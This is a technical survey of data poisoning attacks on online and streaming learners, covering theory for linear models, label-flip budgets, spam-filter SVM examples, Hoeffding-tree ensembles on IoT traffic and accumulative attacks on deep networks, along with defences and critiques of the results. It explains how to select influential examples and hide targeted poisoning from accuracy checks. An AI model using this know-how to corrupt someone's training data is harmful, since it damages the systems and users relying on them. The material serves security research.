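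The number of features matters mainly because having many features allows narrow margins. If all the clean examples in a 10,000-feature stream lay at the two ends of one line through the origin, the margin would be as wide as possible. Each clean example would then correct the weights along the only direction that affects clean predictions, essentially as in the one-weight task. This may be why, when Wang and colleagues attacked real streams, they did more damage on film reviews with 100 features than on 784-feature images, which are more alike in structure, and the least damage on cancer data with nine features.

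A spam filter that uses two ratings, as in the earlier example, corrects both weights after nearly every message. A filter with a separate weight for each word is closer to the 10,000-weight task, because a message corrects only the weights of the words it contains, and a spammer can change thousands of weights with one long message.

A better learner cannot eliminate the harm from poison. *Robust Online Convex Optimization in the Presence of Outliers* (van Erven, Sachs and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose loss counts only on clean examples, as in the 2019 setting. Robust regret is this loss minus that of the best fixed model. Let $D$ be the width of the region that the weights may occupy and $G$ the length of the largest clean gradient. With a filter on extreme gradients, $k$ poison points add at most about $4DG(k+1)$ to the usual limit on regret. No learner can guarantee robust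 regret below $DGk/4$ in general. The proof lets the first $k$ examples pull the weight one way or the other at random and then labels all those that pulled one way as poison, so the learner cannot know in advance which direction to ignore.

The usual regret over $T$ examples grows like $\sqrt T$, so about 1,000 poison points in a stream of a million would not change its order of growth. If a fixed share of the stream is poisoned, however, the added regret grows in proportion to $T$. The method of van Erven and colleagues also requires knowing the maximum number of poison points in advance, and *LEARN* (2024) proposes a variant of online gradient descent that does not.

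The factor $D$ depends on the margin. A classifier that scores at least 1 on every clean example needs weights of length at least $1/\rho$, which is 1 in the one-weight task and 100 in the other. The region must be wide enough to contain such a classifier, so the worst-case damage from each poison point grows as the margin narrows.

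## Attackers who cannot see the rest of the stream

Teach-and-Reinforce requires the attacker to know the whole stream in advance. Zhang and colleagues object that a realistic attacker sees each example only when it arrives and cannot go back to change an earlier one. If Wang and Chaudhuri's attacks worked mainly because the attacker knew the future, which turns the online problem into an offline one, we could learn little from them about what a spammer can do.

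Zhang and colleagues respond by treating the attack as control under uncertainty. Their attacker knows the learner's update rule, its current weights and the data so far. It uses past data to estimate what the source will produce, plans a series of alterations, carries out only the first, and plans again when the next example arrives. Besides the clustering test, where this attacker came within 1% of the clairvoyant one, they ran ten streams of 300 examples drawn from real data, half with online logistic regression and half with clustering. The planning attacker matched the clairvoyant one on the seven streams where it had time to plan 80 steps ahead. On the other three it could plan only 20 steps ahead, and an attacker that had learned its policy beforehand by trial and error did better. The source did not change in any of these tests. For data drawn at random from a finite set, they also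 prove that the loss from not knowing the source shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ observed examples.

These results show that seeing the rest of the stream helps an attacker little, but they don't show how strong an attack must be to ruin a classifier. Margiotta and colleagues studied that question in 2023 with a model simple enough to solve by hand.

### Teacher, student and target

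The analysis involves three models. The teacher, with weights $w^*$, gives every input its correct label. The student is the learner, which takes one gradient step with a constant step size on each batch of $P$ new inputs. The target, with weights $w^\circ$, is the model the attacker wants the student to become. In the solvable case, all three models are linear, a label is a number whose sign gives the class, the loss is the squared difference between output and label, and the inputs are random Gaussian vectors.

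The attacker cannot touch the inputs. It replaces the teacher's label with a mixture of the teacher's and the target's:

$$y = (1-a)\,y^* + a\,y^\circ .$$

If the teacher's output for a message is 2 and the target's is −2, then $a = 0.25$ gives a label of 1. With $a = 0$ the label is the teacher's unaltered output, and with $a = 1$ it is the target's output.

Let $d$ be the student's distance from the teacher, as a share of the distance between teacher and target. A student with $d = 0$ has learned the correct model, and one with $d = 1$ has become the target. When the student lies on the line between them, the attacker's cost per step is

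$$C a^2 + (1-d)^2 ,$$

in units of the mean squared difference between the teacher's and the target's outputs. The first term is the price of altering labels and the second penalises the remaining distance to the target. A high $C$ makes alteration expensive and the attack weak. The attacker minimises the discounted sum of these costs over a long stream, so the point where the student settles matters far more than the path it takes there.

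### Where the student settles

Suppose the attacker uses the same $a$ for every batch and the batches are large. The labels that reach the student are then exactly the outputs of a linear model with weights $(1-a)w^* + a w^\circ$. The student learns that model, so $d = a$, and the cost per step becomes $Ca^2 + (1-a)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $Ca = 1-a$, and therefore

$$d = \frac{1}{C+1}.$$

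At $C = 4$ the student settles a fifth of the way to the target, and at $C = 1$ it settles halfway. No value of $C$ deters the attacker completely, because the penalty for a very small alteration is proportional to its square.

If the target reverses every label, $w^\circ = -w^*$ and the student's weights are $(1-2d)\,w^*$. Only their direction affects the predictions, so the student gets everything right while $d$ is below ½ and everything wrong above it. The change happens at $C = 1$. Between $C = 1.01$ and $C = 0.99$ the student moves only from 0.4975 to 0.5025, yet its accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. (Two formulas in the paper print this step the wrong way round, with perfect accuracy for $C$ below 1. The paper's own argument about signs gives the version here.)

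The jump is this abrupt only if the target is exactly opposite to the teacher. With a target of the same length at 170° to the teacher, the student's accuracy is 78% at $C = 1.2$, 53% at $C = 1$ and 24% at $C = 0.8$. With a target at right angles to the teacher, the accuracy falls smoothly, is 75% at $C = 1$, and never drops below 50%.

This kind of attack is hard to notice from accuracy alone. Consider a spam filter with weights (1, −1) and an attacker whose target is the reversed model. At $d = 0.4$ the filter's weights are (0.2, −0.2), so it sorts mail exactly as before, but its scores are a fifth of their former size. With a step size of 0.01, a curvature of 1 and an attacker with $C = 0.5$, the filter makes no errors for about 138 batches and then gets everything wrong. A provider who monitored the scores as well as the error rate would see the scores shrink before the errors began.

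### Choosing the alteration batch by batch

A constant attack does not depend on what is in the batch, but some inputs move the student much further than others. Let $z$ measure how far an input extends along the line from teacher to target, scaled so that $z^2$ averages 1. The teacher's and target's labels differ in proportion to $z$, and the gradient multiplies that difference by the input, so the push toward the target is proportional to $a z^2$. For a batch of $P$ inputs, the push is proportional to $a s$, where $s$ is the average of $z^2$ over the batch.

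The student settles where the average push equals the average pull back toward the teacher, which means that the average of $as$ equals $d$. The attacker wants to achieve this with the smallest average $a^2$. The cheapest way is to make $a$ proportional to $s$, altering labels heavily when the batch is influential and lightly when it is not. Since $s^2$ averages $1 + 2/P$, the average of $a^2$ comes to

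$$\frac{P}{P+2}\,d^2$$

instead of $d^2$. The attacker in effect pays $\frac{P}{P+2}C$ where the constant attacker pays $C$, and the same minimisation as before gives

$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C + 1}.$$

Margiotta and colleagues derive this steady state for their greedy attacker, and the table applies it at $C = 1$. The last column gives the value of $C$ below which a student with an exactly opposed target gets every prediction wrong.

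| Batch size $P$ | Where the student settles, $d$ | Average alteration $a$ | Price at which accuracy collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.02 |
| Very large | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When each batch is a single example, the attacker moves labels only a quarter of the way to the target on average, but the student settles three quarters of the way there. The attacker's total cost per step is half that of the constant attack. The advantage comes from variation between batches. The standard deviation of $s$ is 1.41 for single examples and 0.14 for batches of 100, so large batches are too similar for the attacker to gain much by choosing among them.

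The formula lets the attacker push a label past the target's own. At $P = 1$ and $C = 1$, the best alteration is $z^2/4$, which exceeds 1 for the roughly 5% of inputs with $|z|$ above 2. If the learner rejected such labels, the attacker would lose part of its gain.

Margiotta and colleagues also consider an attacker who sets a separate $a$ for each example in the batch. The calculation for a single example then applies to each one. If the penalty on the attacker is averaged over the examples, the student settles at $1/(C/3+1)$ regardless of batch size. Larger batches therefore protect a learner only from an attacker who must use the same $a$ for the whole batch.

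### Two different greedy attackers

Zhang and colleagues found greedy attacks nearly useless. On their clustering task, the greedy attacker scored 3,372, compared with 3,643 for no attack, and on all ten real-data streams it did only slightly better than no attack. Margiotta and colleagues, however, conclude that greedy attacks can be extremely efficient.

The two attackers differ in how much weight they give to the future. The 2019 attacker is greedy and minimises only the cost of the current step. With the step size of 0.01 used there, an alteration shifts the next model by at most a hundredth of the size of the alteration, so the gain justifies only a small change. For a cluster centre at 1 with a target of 3, the settings in that test make the greedy attacker move a data point by only about 0.2.

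The same alteration also shifts later models. With a constant step size $\eta$ and a curvature of 1, its total effect on them is about $1/\eta$ times its effect on the next model. The 2023 attacker still chooses one batch at a time, but it multiplies the penalty on the student's remaining distance by a weight that accounts for future effects. In the linear model with small steps, a weight of $1/\eta$ accounts for the whole effect and gives the formula above.

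The results for Zhang and colleagues' planning attackers fit this explanation. In several logistic-regression tests, the attackers made large alterations early, which raised their accumulated cost above that of no attack during the first 50 or so rounds. After that, small alterations were enough to keep the model near the target, and the attackers' cost fell quickly.

### When knowing the future is worth anything

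Margiotta and colleagues compare the constant and greedy attacks with a clairvoyant attack and a reinforcement learning attack, in which a program learns by trial and error which $a$ to choose for each state of the student and each batch.

In the linear model, a simple argument shows why knowing future batches helps the attacker so little. If the steps are small and the source does not change, the student's weights barely change from one batch to the next. The best alteration of the current batch depends on those weights and on how influential the batch is, and the attacker can see both. Knowing that an influential batch will come next gives no reason to alter the current one differently, because the attacker's objective penalizes each alteration separately.

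A fixed budget links the attacker's decisions, because each poison point used now leaves one fewer for later. An attacker who knows the source can still come close to the best choice. If it may alter 1,000 labels in a stream of 10,000 single examples and wants the most influential ones, it can alter the label of every example with $|z|$ above 1.645. About 1,000 examples will qualify, give or take 30, so the attacker only has to handle a small shortfall or surplus at the end.

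Knowing the rest of the stream helps an attacker more when the data source drifts. Large steps also make the order of particular batches matter, because a single update can move the student a long way. The steady-state analysis covers neither case.

### The price decides whether small batches help

The small-batch advantage depends on the form of the attacker's penalty. For a given $a$, the penalty $Ca^2$ is the same for every example. But the teacher's and target's outputs are far apart for an influential example, so the same $a$ changes its label more.

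Suppose instead that the attacker's penalty were the squared change in the label itself. The penalty for an influential example would then be larger in exact proportion to how much further it moves the student. The best attack would use the same $a$ everywhere, and the student would settle at $1/(C+1)$ for any batch size.

How to measure the difficulty of changing a label depends on the system. Reporting a message as "not spam" takes one click whether the message is blatant advertising or a borderline newsletter, so influential labels take no more effort to change than others, and the small-batch result should apply. If the main constraint is the risk of detection, marking a blatant message as legitimate is probably riskier, and the advantage shrinks.

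### When the attacker controls part of each batch

Few attackers can change every label. Margiotta and colleagues extend the analysis to an attacker who can alter only part of each batch. In the linear model with large batches, if the attacker controls a random fraction $\rho$ of the examples and uses the same $a$ for all of them, the unaltered labels dilute the altered ones, so $d = \rho a$.

If the labels cannot go beyond the target's, then $a$ is at most 1 and $d$ is at most $\rho$. An attacker with less than half of the data can't reverse the predictions, however cheap the alterations are. If the labels can take any value, the attacker can compensate for limited access by overshooting, since $a = 2$ on a quarter of the batch has the same effect as $a = 0.5$ on all of it. With a price of $C$ for each altered example, the best choice gives

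$$d = \frac{1}{C/\rho + 1},$$

so accuracy collapses at $C = \rho$ instead of $C = 1$. An attacker who controls a quarter of the data needs alterations to be four times as cheap.

These limits hold for an attacker who cannot choose which examples to alter. An attacker who can read the whole batch and give the target's labels to the examples with the largest $|z|$ needs to alter far fewer. In the linear model with an opposed target, reversing the labels of the most influential 12% of examples brings the student to the halfway point, because those examples supply half of the total pull. The effect is larger under the squared loss, where an example's pull grows with the square of $z$, than under the logistic loss, where it grows more slowly.

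### Tests on real images

Margiotta and colleagues tested their conclusions on two image classification problems, using streams of 100,000 batches. To tell handwritten 1s from 7s in MNIST, they used logistic regression and LeNet, a small convolutional network. To tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, they used the larger networks VGG11 and ResNet18, in which only the last layer kept learning.

In agreement with the theory, greedy attacks also worked well on real data and were especially efficient when the data arrived in small batches. The agreement is less surprising for VGG11 and ResNet18 than it may seem, because a network that trains only its last layer is a linear classifier on fixed features, which is close to the case the theory solves. Networks whose features change during the attack are a harder test, and the image experiments do little to test them.

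The length of the streams also limits the conclusions. The steady state describes a student after a long attack, and an attacker with a few hundred batches may not get it there. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 training images of cats and dogs, so a stream of 100,000 batches has to repeat each image many times, even with one image per batch. Real streams rarely repeat data this much, and their distribution usually drifts.

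The experiments also use soft labels, so the attacker can submit a label that is, say, 30% cat. People who label data usually have to choose one class. An attacker with this restriction can still produce the same average update, because the gradient of both the squared and the logistic loss is linear in the label. Flipping each label with probability $a$ has the same average effect as moving every label by $a$, and small steps average out the added noise. The attacker's penalty is now proportional to the number of flips instead of $a^2$, and minimising $Ca + (1-a)^2$ gives $a = 1 - C/2$. The collapse still comes at $C = 1$, but at $C = 2$ or above the attacker no longer gains anything.

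Finally, the student has no defence and trusts every label. A learner that checked incoming labels against a small trusted set would catch many of these attacks. Bose and colleagues have since derived guarantees against attackers who adapt to the model in this way.

### Flipping whole labels under a budget

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) brings the greedy attack closer to practical conditions by limiting the attacker to label flips under a strict budget. In each round, the attacker controls a fraction $k$ of the batch and may flip a fraction $b$ of the labels it controls, so at most a fraction $kb$ of the batch's labels change.

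In each round, the attacker flips labels to make the current gradient point as far as possible from the clean one, because finding the flips that do the most damage to the final model would require searching every combination over the whole run. For each example it controls, the attacker computes how much the best wrong label would turn the gradient, then flips the examples with the highest scores until the budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that no other set of flips does better on this one-round objective for logistic regression with any number of classes, when the server averages the gradients. They leave open the problem of finding the best sequence of flips over a whole run.

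The experiments covered all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with logistic regression and a two-layer network. Chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips, and the reported damage was substantial with 5% of the labels altered. The attack also worked when the server replaced the average with a median or a trimmed mean, two rules meant to resist outliers. The learners trained for 200 epochs on fixed data while the attacker chose new flips as the model changed, so the tests measure the effect of repeated greedy choices, not of a single pass.

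For a fixed product $kb$, attackers often did more damage by reaching more of the batch than by flipping a larger share of the labels in a small part of it. The linear model shows why. The table gives how far the student moves toward an opposed target if the attacker reverses 5% of the labels, choosing the most influential ones it can reach.

| Share of the batch the attacker can reach, $k$ | Share of those labels it flips, $b$ | Where the student settles, $d$ |
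|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 25% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.22 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.28 |

The same number of flips moves the student more than five times as far when the attacker can choose from the whole batch. As in the small-batch effect, the attacker gains by being selective. The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of a provider's risk. A compromised labelling tool that sees all the mail but changes one label in twenty can be more dangerous than a dishonest annotator who mislabels every message in a small share of it.

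El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi assume an attacker that still reads the model's weights and the clean gradient at every round, but they suggest that one without this access could train a substitute model on the data it controls. How much weaker the attack becomes depends on how well the substitute ranks the examples, since the attacker uses the model only to rank them.

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* models poisoning as a game between an attacker and a learner, neither of whom can see past or future tasks. The attacker knows the current model and the current task's data. The learner chooses how strongly to keep its weights near their previous values. If the attacker poisons a fixed share of the tasks with a consistent shift, then on some problems no such learner can guarantee convergence to the correct model, even when each alteration is bounded. The learner cannot distinguish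 the shift from a genuine change in the data.

A learner can withstand bounded noise more easily when the noise has no consistent direction, and the paper proves that the learner can still converge in that case. Similarly, if the attacker's pushes on the linear student average to zero, $d$ also averages to zero and the student settles at the teacher. An attacker who wants a lasting effect has to keep pushing in one direction.

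## Measured damage to online SVMs, decision trees and deep networks

Researchers have also poisoned streams that train support vector machines, decision trees and deep networks. The attacks, poison rates and measures of damage differ a good deal from study to study, and from those in the linear experiments.

### Support vector machines and one chosen input

A linear support vector machine (SVM) predicts like logistic regression but trains on the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)$. Each online update shrinks the weights and, if $y\,w^\top x$ is below 1, also adds $\eta\,y x$. An example is therefore added with the full step size $\eta$ or not at all, whereas logistic regression scales each example by how wrong the model was.

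Burkard and Lagesse (2017), in *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*, attacked an SVM trained on a data stream to make the final classifier mislabel one input chosen in advance, a narrower goal than lowering accuracy. They examined how the attack affects the usual measures of a model's performance and proposed a new measure for detecting the attack in progress. A year later, Wang and Chaudhuri called this the earlier work closest to their own, in which the attacker could have more general goals.

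The spam filter shows why the usual measures can miss a targeted attack. Suppose the filter is an SVM with weights (1, −1), a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.4$. A spammer wants it to accept the message with features (0.8, −0.5), so he sends copies of that message labelled "legitimate", with no other mail in between. After twelve copies the filter accepts the message, but its weights are (−0.16, −0.13), so it also accepts obvious spam with features (1, −1), and anyone who checks its accuracy will notice.

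The filter could also have a third feature, with a starting weight of 0, that equals 1 only when a message contains a certain rare product name. If the spammer's message contains that name, six copies are enough to get it accepted. The weights become (0.35, −0.51, −0.54), and the filter still blocks the obvious spam and the same message without the name. If the spammer's message appears once in a test set of 10,000, the measured accuracy drops by 0.01 percentage points.

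### How a tree grows from a stream

A decision tree classifies an example by testing one feature at a time until the example reaches a leaf, which holds a predicted label. Standard algorithms build the tree by comparing all possible tests on the whole data set, which a streaming learner does not have. A Hoeffding tree instead counts at each leaf how often each class occurred with each range of feature values. It uses these counts to compute the information gain of each possible test, which is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that the result would remove.

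The tree must then decide when it has enough examples to choose a question. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error after $n$ examples:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R$ is 1 for a two-class problem and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a mistake. The leaf splits once the best question leads the second best by more than $\varepsilon$. With a typical $\delta$ of $10^{-7}$, the margin is 0.20 after 200 examples and 0.05 after about 3,200. Implementations usually add a tie rule, which splits the leaf anyway once the margin falls below a threshold such as 0.05.

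Random label flips delay splits more than they cause wrong ones. Suppose one feature separates two equally common classes perfectly, with a gain of 1 bit. If an attacker flips 20% of the labels at random, the gain falls to 0.28, which still exceeds the margin after 200 examples. With 40% flipped, the gain is 0.03, and the leaf doesn't split until the tie rule applies, after about 3,200 examples. It most likely still splits on the right feature, and 60% of the labels in each new leaf are correct, so the tree predicts the correct class.

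An attacker who chooses which labels to flip could do more damage. A basic Hoeffding tree never revisits a split, so relabelling the first 200 examples to agree with an irrelevant feature would permanently put a useless split at the top of the tree. The tree can still recover by splitting on relevant features further down, but this takes more data.

### How adaptive trees and ensembles replace weak parts

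Some trees can undo their splits. A Hoeffding Adaptive Tree monitors the error of each branch, grows an alternative when the error rises, and replaces the branch if the alternative is more accurate.

Ensembles apply the same idea to whole trees. They train several trees on the same stream, counting each example a random number of times for each tree, and predict by combining the trees' votes. Leveraging Bagging resets the tree with the highest error when a drift detector, a statistical test for changes in the stream, signals a change. Adaptive Random Forest also limits each split to a random subset of the features. It starts growing a replacement for a tree at the first warning of a change and swaps it in if a detector confirms the change. Streaming Random Patches replaces trees in a similar way, but gives each tree its own subset of features for all its splits.

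Replacing a model helps when the data really change, but a drift detector cannot distinguish real change from poisoned labels by the error rate alone. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, warn that an attacker could trigger false alarms and make a learner discard good models too early. The replacement would then learn from the recent, poisoned part of the stream. However, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, show that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them.

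### Label flips in IoT traffic

In an October 2026 study, Nwokoye and colleagues tested all five tree learners against two attacks on IoTID20, a data set of network traffic from internet-connected devices such as household appliances. The first attack, label flipping, gives randomly chosen training examples a different class. The second, noise injection, keeps the labels but shifts every feature of the chosen examples by a random amount of up to 10% of its range.

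The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker alters, so at a rate of 1.0 the attacker has altered every example. The study's figures are consistent with a two-class problem, where flipping every label produces a consistent stream for the opposite task. A learner that mastered that task would misclassify every correctly labeled example, so low accuracy at this rate does not show that a learner is fragile.

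The table gives percent accuracy under label flipping at rates of 0, 0.4 and 1.0. The defended learners used adversarial training, which adds corrupted examples to each update.

| Learner | Undefended, 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Defended, 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 94.2 | 5.8 | 70.3 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.8 | 19.1 | 5.8 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 54.3 |
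| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2 | 83.9 | 5.8 | 12.3 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Streaming Random Patches | 93.6 | 28.6 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 90.6 |

The two single trees' reported accuracy of 94.2%, precision and F1-score (a measure that combines precision and recall) match those of a classifier that always predicts the larger class, so their lack of any loss at a flip rate of 0.4 does not show that they resist poisoning. Even without an attack, none of the five undefended learners was more accurate than that. With 40% of the labels flipped, the larger class still has about 59% of the labels, so a tree that always predicts the most common label is unaffected. Its accuracy would fall to 5.8% if the attacker flipped more than half. The linear student with an exactly opposed target had the same threshold.

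The damage to Leveraging Bagging and Streaming Random Patches at a rate of 0.4 is harder to explain. Their accuracies fell to 19% and 29%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, although most of the labels were still correct. Random noise would push a learner toward guessing, so something must have made these learners systematically wrong. Nwokoye and colleagues report the share of altered examples but not their positions. If the altered examples came in a run late in the stream, an ensemble that had just replaced its members could have learned mostly from reversed labels. That would fit the results, but they did not test it.

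*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested offline learners by flipping 5 to 20% of the labels in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST image sets. A random forest, which combines trees built on the whole data set, lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy. Logistic regression lost 2.4 points on MNIST with only 5% of labels flipped. The forest's small loss agrees with the calculation for the Hoeffding tree, where random flips leave the correct label in the majority at each leaf. It also suggests that averaging many trees does not itself make an ensemble fragile, and that the streaming ensembles may have collapsed because of how they weight or discard data.

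### Why the defence gave erratic results

Adversarial training sharply reduced the accuracy of several learners even without poisoned data. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 5.8% for the Hoeffding Tree and from 93.6% to 11.2% for Streaming Random Patches.

The design of the defence probably explains this. After any poisoning, the defence applies the same attack to a copy of each example and trains on both versions. In a two-class problem, if the defence flips the label of every copy, the learner receives each example once with each label, whether or not the attacker flipped its label. The labels then cancel out, and small details such as the order of the two versions determine the learner's predictions. The defended Hoeffding Tree scored exactly the same at all three rates, which is consistent with this explanation.

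It also casts doubt on the study's best result against label flipping, the 90.6% that defended Streaming Random Patches reached with every label flipped. The same defended model reached only 11.2% on the clean stream. If the later copy counts for more, that copy would be correct when every label is flipped and wrong when none are. A provider does not know the flipping rate in advance, and always predicting the larger class would have scored higher in both cases.

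### Noise in the features

Noise injection did less damage, and more of it did not always do more.

| Learner | Undefended, 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Defended, 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding Tree | 94.2 | 90.5 | 94.2 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 89.1 | 80.3 |
| Leveraging Bagging | 89.4 | 60.7 | 94.2 | 94.8 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 94.2 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
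| Streaming Random Patches | 94.2 | 89.2 | 93.4 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 94.3 |

Undefended Leveraging Bagging lost 29 points when 40% of its examples were corrupted, but gained 5 points when 100% were. Adaptive Random Forest had its best result, 98.1%, at 40% corruption. At 40%, the Hoeffding Tree's accuracy fell, but its F1-score rose from 0.914 to 0.922 because the tree had started to identify some examples of the smaller class.

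Nwokoye and colleagues used one data set and did not compare repeated runs, which they list as future work. Their unpoisoned results give a rough idea of the variation. Two undefended learners scored differently in the two experiments, by 0.4 points for Leveraging Bagging and 0.6 for Streaming Random Patches, so differences this small are not meaningful here. The 29-point loss is much larger, but without more runs it is unclear how often it would recur.

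The study also asked whether drift alarms coincide with poisoned examples. The detector it relied on most, which reacts when errors come closer together, raised 13 alarms for the undefended Hoeffding Tree with no attack and 10 with every label flipped. Nwokoye and colleagues found that none of the alarms under label flipping coincided with a poisoned example. But at a rate of 1.0 every training example is poisoned, so any alarm during training would coincide with one. The detector was presumably monitoring predictions on other, clean data. If so, the comparison is little evidence of whether drift alarms reveal poison.

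### Damage that builds up in a deep network

The attacks on linear learners mostly cause harm in proportion to the amount of poisoned data the model has trained on. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) showed that a deep network's weights can also accumulate damage that does not lower its accuracy until a later update.

The experiment used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs, or full passes through the data. The attack then used a series of manipulated updates to change the weights while accuracy stayed near its former level. One further batch, called the trigger batch, made accuracy collapse.

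A short calculation shows how a single batch can do this. After one step of size $\beta$, the loss on held-out data changes by approximately

$$-\beta\; g_{\text{val}}^\top\, g_{\text{batch}},$$

where $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient on the held-out data and $g_{\text{batch}}$ the gradient on the new batch. In a normally trained model the two gradients roughly agree, so the loss falls. If earlier updates have moved the weights to a place where they point in opposite directions, the same step raises the loss, even if the batch is honest.

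A linear learner with a convex loss and small steps can't get into quite this state. It can also be damaged before its accuracy drops, as with the linear student whose scores shrank for many batches before its predictions reversed. But clean data pull that student back toward the correct model, on average, whereas a clean batch triggered the deep network's collapse.

Pang and colleagues simulated online learning and federated learning. In online learning, the attacker makes small changes to the pixels of training images. In federated learning, many devices keep their own data and send model updates to a server that adds them up, and the attacker alters those updates. The table shows accuracy just before and after the last batch.

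| Simulation | Earlier manipulated updates | Last batch | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | None | Honest | 83.4% | 84.1% |
| Online | Yes | Honest | 80.9% | 76.9% |
| Online | None | Altered images | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| Online | Yes | Altered images | 81.2% | 70.1% |
| Federated | None | Altered updates | 83.4% | 72.1% |
| Federated | Yes | Honest | 82.1% | 27.7% |

In the rows with altered images, each pixel can change by up to a tenth of its range. In the federated rows, the server shortens any update with a length above 10.

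The most striking result, the fall in accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66% after one honest batch, comes from the federated simulation, where the attacker changes the updates rather than the training data. The poisoned stages took 1,000 updates, or two epochs. An attacker who could only edit images did less damage. In those tests, the last batch after the manipulated updates lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points. The drop was 12 points in a version that also raised the optimiser's momentum, which an attacker who only supplies data would not normally control.

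Longer preparation caused more damage. In a federated test, accuracy after an honest last batch was 84% when 50 manipulated updates preceded it, 63% with 200 and 42% with 500. If the server did not limit the norm of updates, a single scaled-up poisoned update could reduce accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

Two epochs out of 42 are only 4.8% of the data fed to the network, but the attacker controlled all of the data during those two epochs. Pang and colleagues also tested smaller shares in the online simulation. Altering a tenth of each batch instead of all of it reduced the drop from 6.7 to 2.2 points in one version of the attack and from 12.0 to 6.2 points in a stronger one.

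Some of the drop may come from the poisoned updates that preceded the last, honest batch. The network trained with a momentum of 0.9, which carries most of each update's motion into the next, so the update on honest images still contained movement from the poisoned ones.

*PACOL* (2023) studied networks that learn a sequence of tasks and found that an attacker can make them forget an earlier task by poisoning only the data of later tasks. Even randomly flipping labels was a strong attack.

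### Checking new data against an earlier model

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, proposed detecting this kind of poison by keeping an earlier copy of the model and comparing its output on each new example with the current model's. The attacker designs the poison for the current weights, so the two outputs tend to differ more on poisoned examples than on clean ones.

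How well this separates poisoned images from clean ones depends on the network and the age of the saved copy. With ResNet-18 and a copy from 28 epochs earlier, the average difference was 4.02 for poisoned images and 0.73 for clean ones. With VGG-11, poisoned images had a smaller average difference than clean ones for five of the six copies between 4 and 24 epochs old. Their difference was clearly larger only with copies at least 28 epochs old. A defender who used too recent a copy could therefore treat clean data as suspicious.

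Their defence adjusts suspicious images to fit their labels better and stops once the difference is small enough. On CIFAR-10, an undefended network's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 75.7% during the poisoned stage and to 50.4% after the trigger batch. The network ended at 77.3% with the defence, compared with 75.1% when the size of the gradients was limited and 75.3% with adversarial training, which here corrects every image. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, all three methods ended at 88 to 89%, within half a point of each other, compared with 70.4% with no defence. The new method's main advantage over adversarial training is on clean CIFAR-10 data, where it kept 84.7% accuracy and adversarial training kept 77.2%.

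In this experiment the undefended network had already lost more than ten points before the trigger batch, and a single poisoned batch pushed its loss past the threshold that ended the stage. Anyone monitoring the model would notice a loss that large. The warning sign in the 2021 federated test was much smaller, a loss of about one point. Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and limited the difference in outputs to avoid it. Under the tightest limit, the trigger batch caused a loss of 5 points instead of 30.

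### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Learner and data | Poison | Share poisoned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwokoye and colleagues | Five undefended tree learners, network traffic | Random label flips | 40% of the training data | From 90–94% to 19–94% |
| Nwokoye and colleagues | The same | Noise in the features | 40% of the training data | From 89–94% to 61–98% |
| Pang and colleagues, online | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Small pixel changes | Up to all images after the clean epochs | 3 to 12 points lost in the last update |
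| Pang and colleagues, federated | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Altered model updates | All updates in two of 42 epochs | 82% to 28% in the last update |
| Zhu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, undefended | Small pixel changes | All images after the clean epochs | 86% to 50% over the attack |

Overall accuracy can be a poor warning sign of poisoning in all three kinds of learner. The SVM can misclassify one message the attacker chose and still get almost everything else right. A tree that always predicts the larger class scores 94.2% whether or not someone has flipped 40% of its labels. The deep network's accuracy drops by only about one point before it drops by fifty. A provider who monitors only accuracy may therefore learn of an attack late or not at all.

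The accuracy figures are not enough to rank the learners by robustness, because the baseline differs between datasets. Always predicting the larger class scores 94.2% on the network traffic data, while always predicting any one class scores 10% on CIFAR-10. The deep network, at 27.7%, therefore retained some of what it had learned, but the single trees, at 94.2%, did no better than always predicting the larger class.

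The poison rates are also hard to compare. The IoT attacker alters examples at random and needs no knowledge of the model, while the attackers on deep networks compute each change from the current weights, which can make a small share of poison far more harmful. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's work on chosen label flips showed that difference at equal rates within one setting, but the deep-network and tree experiments have no common baseline.

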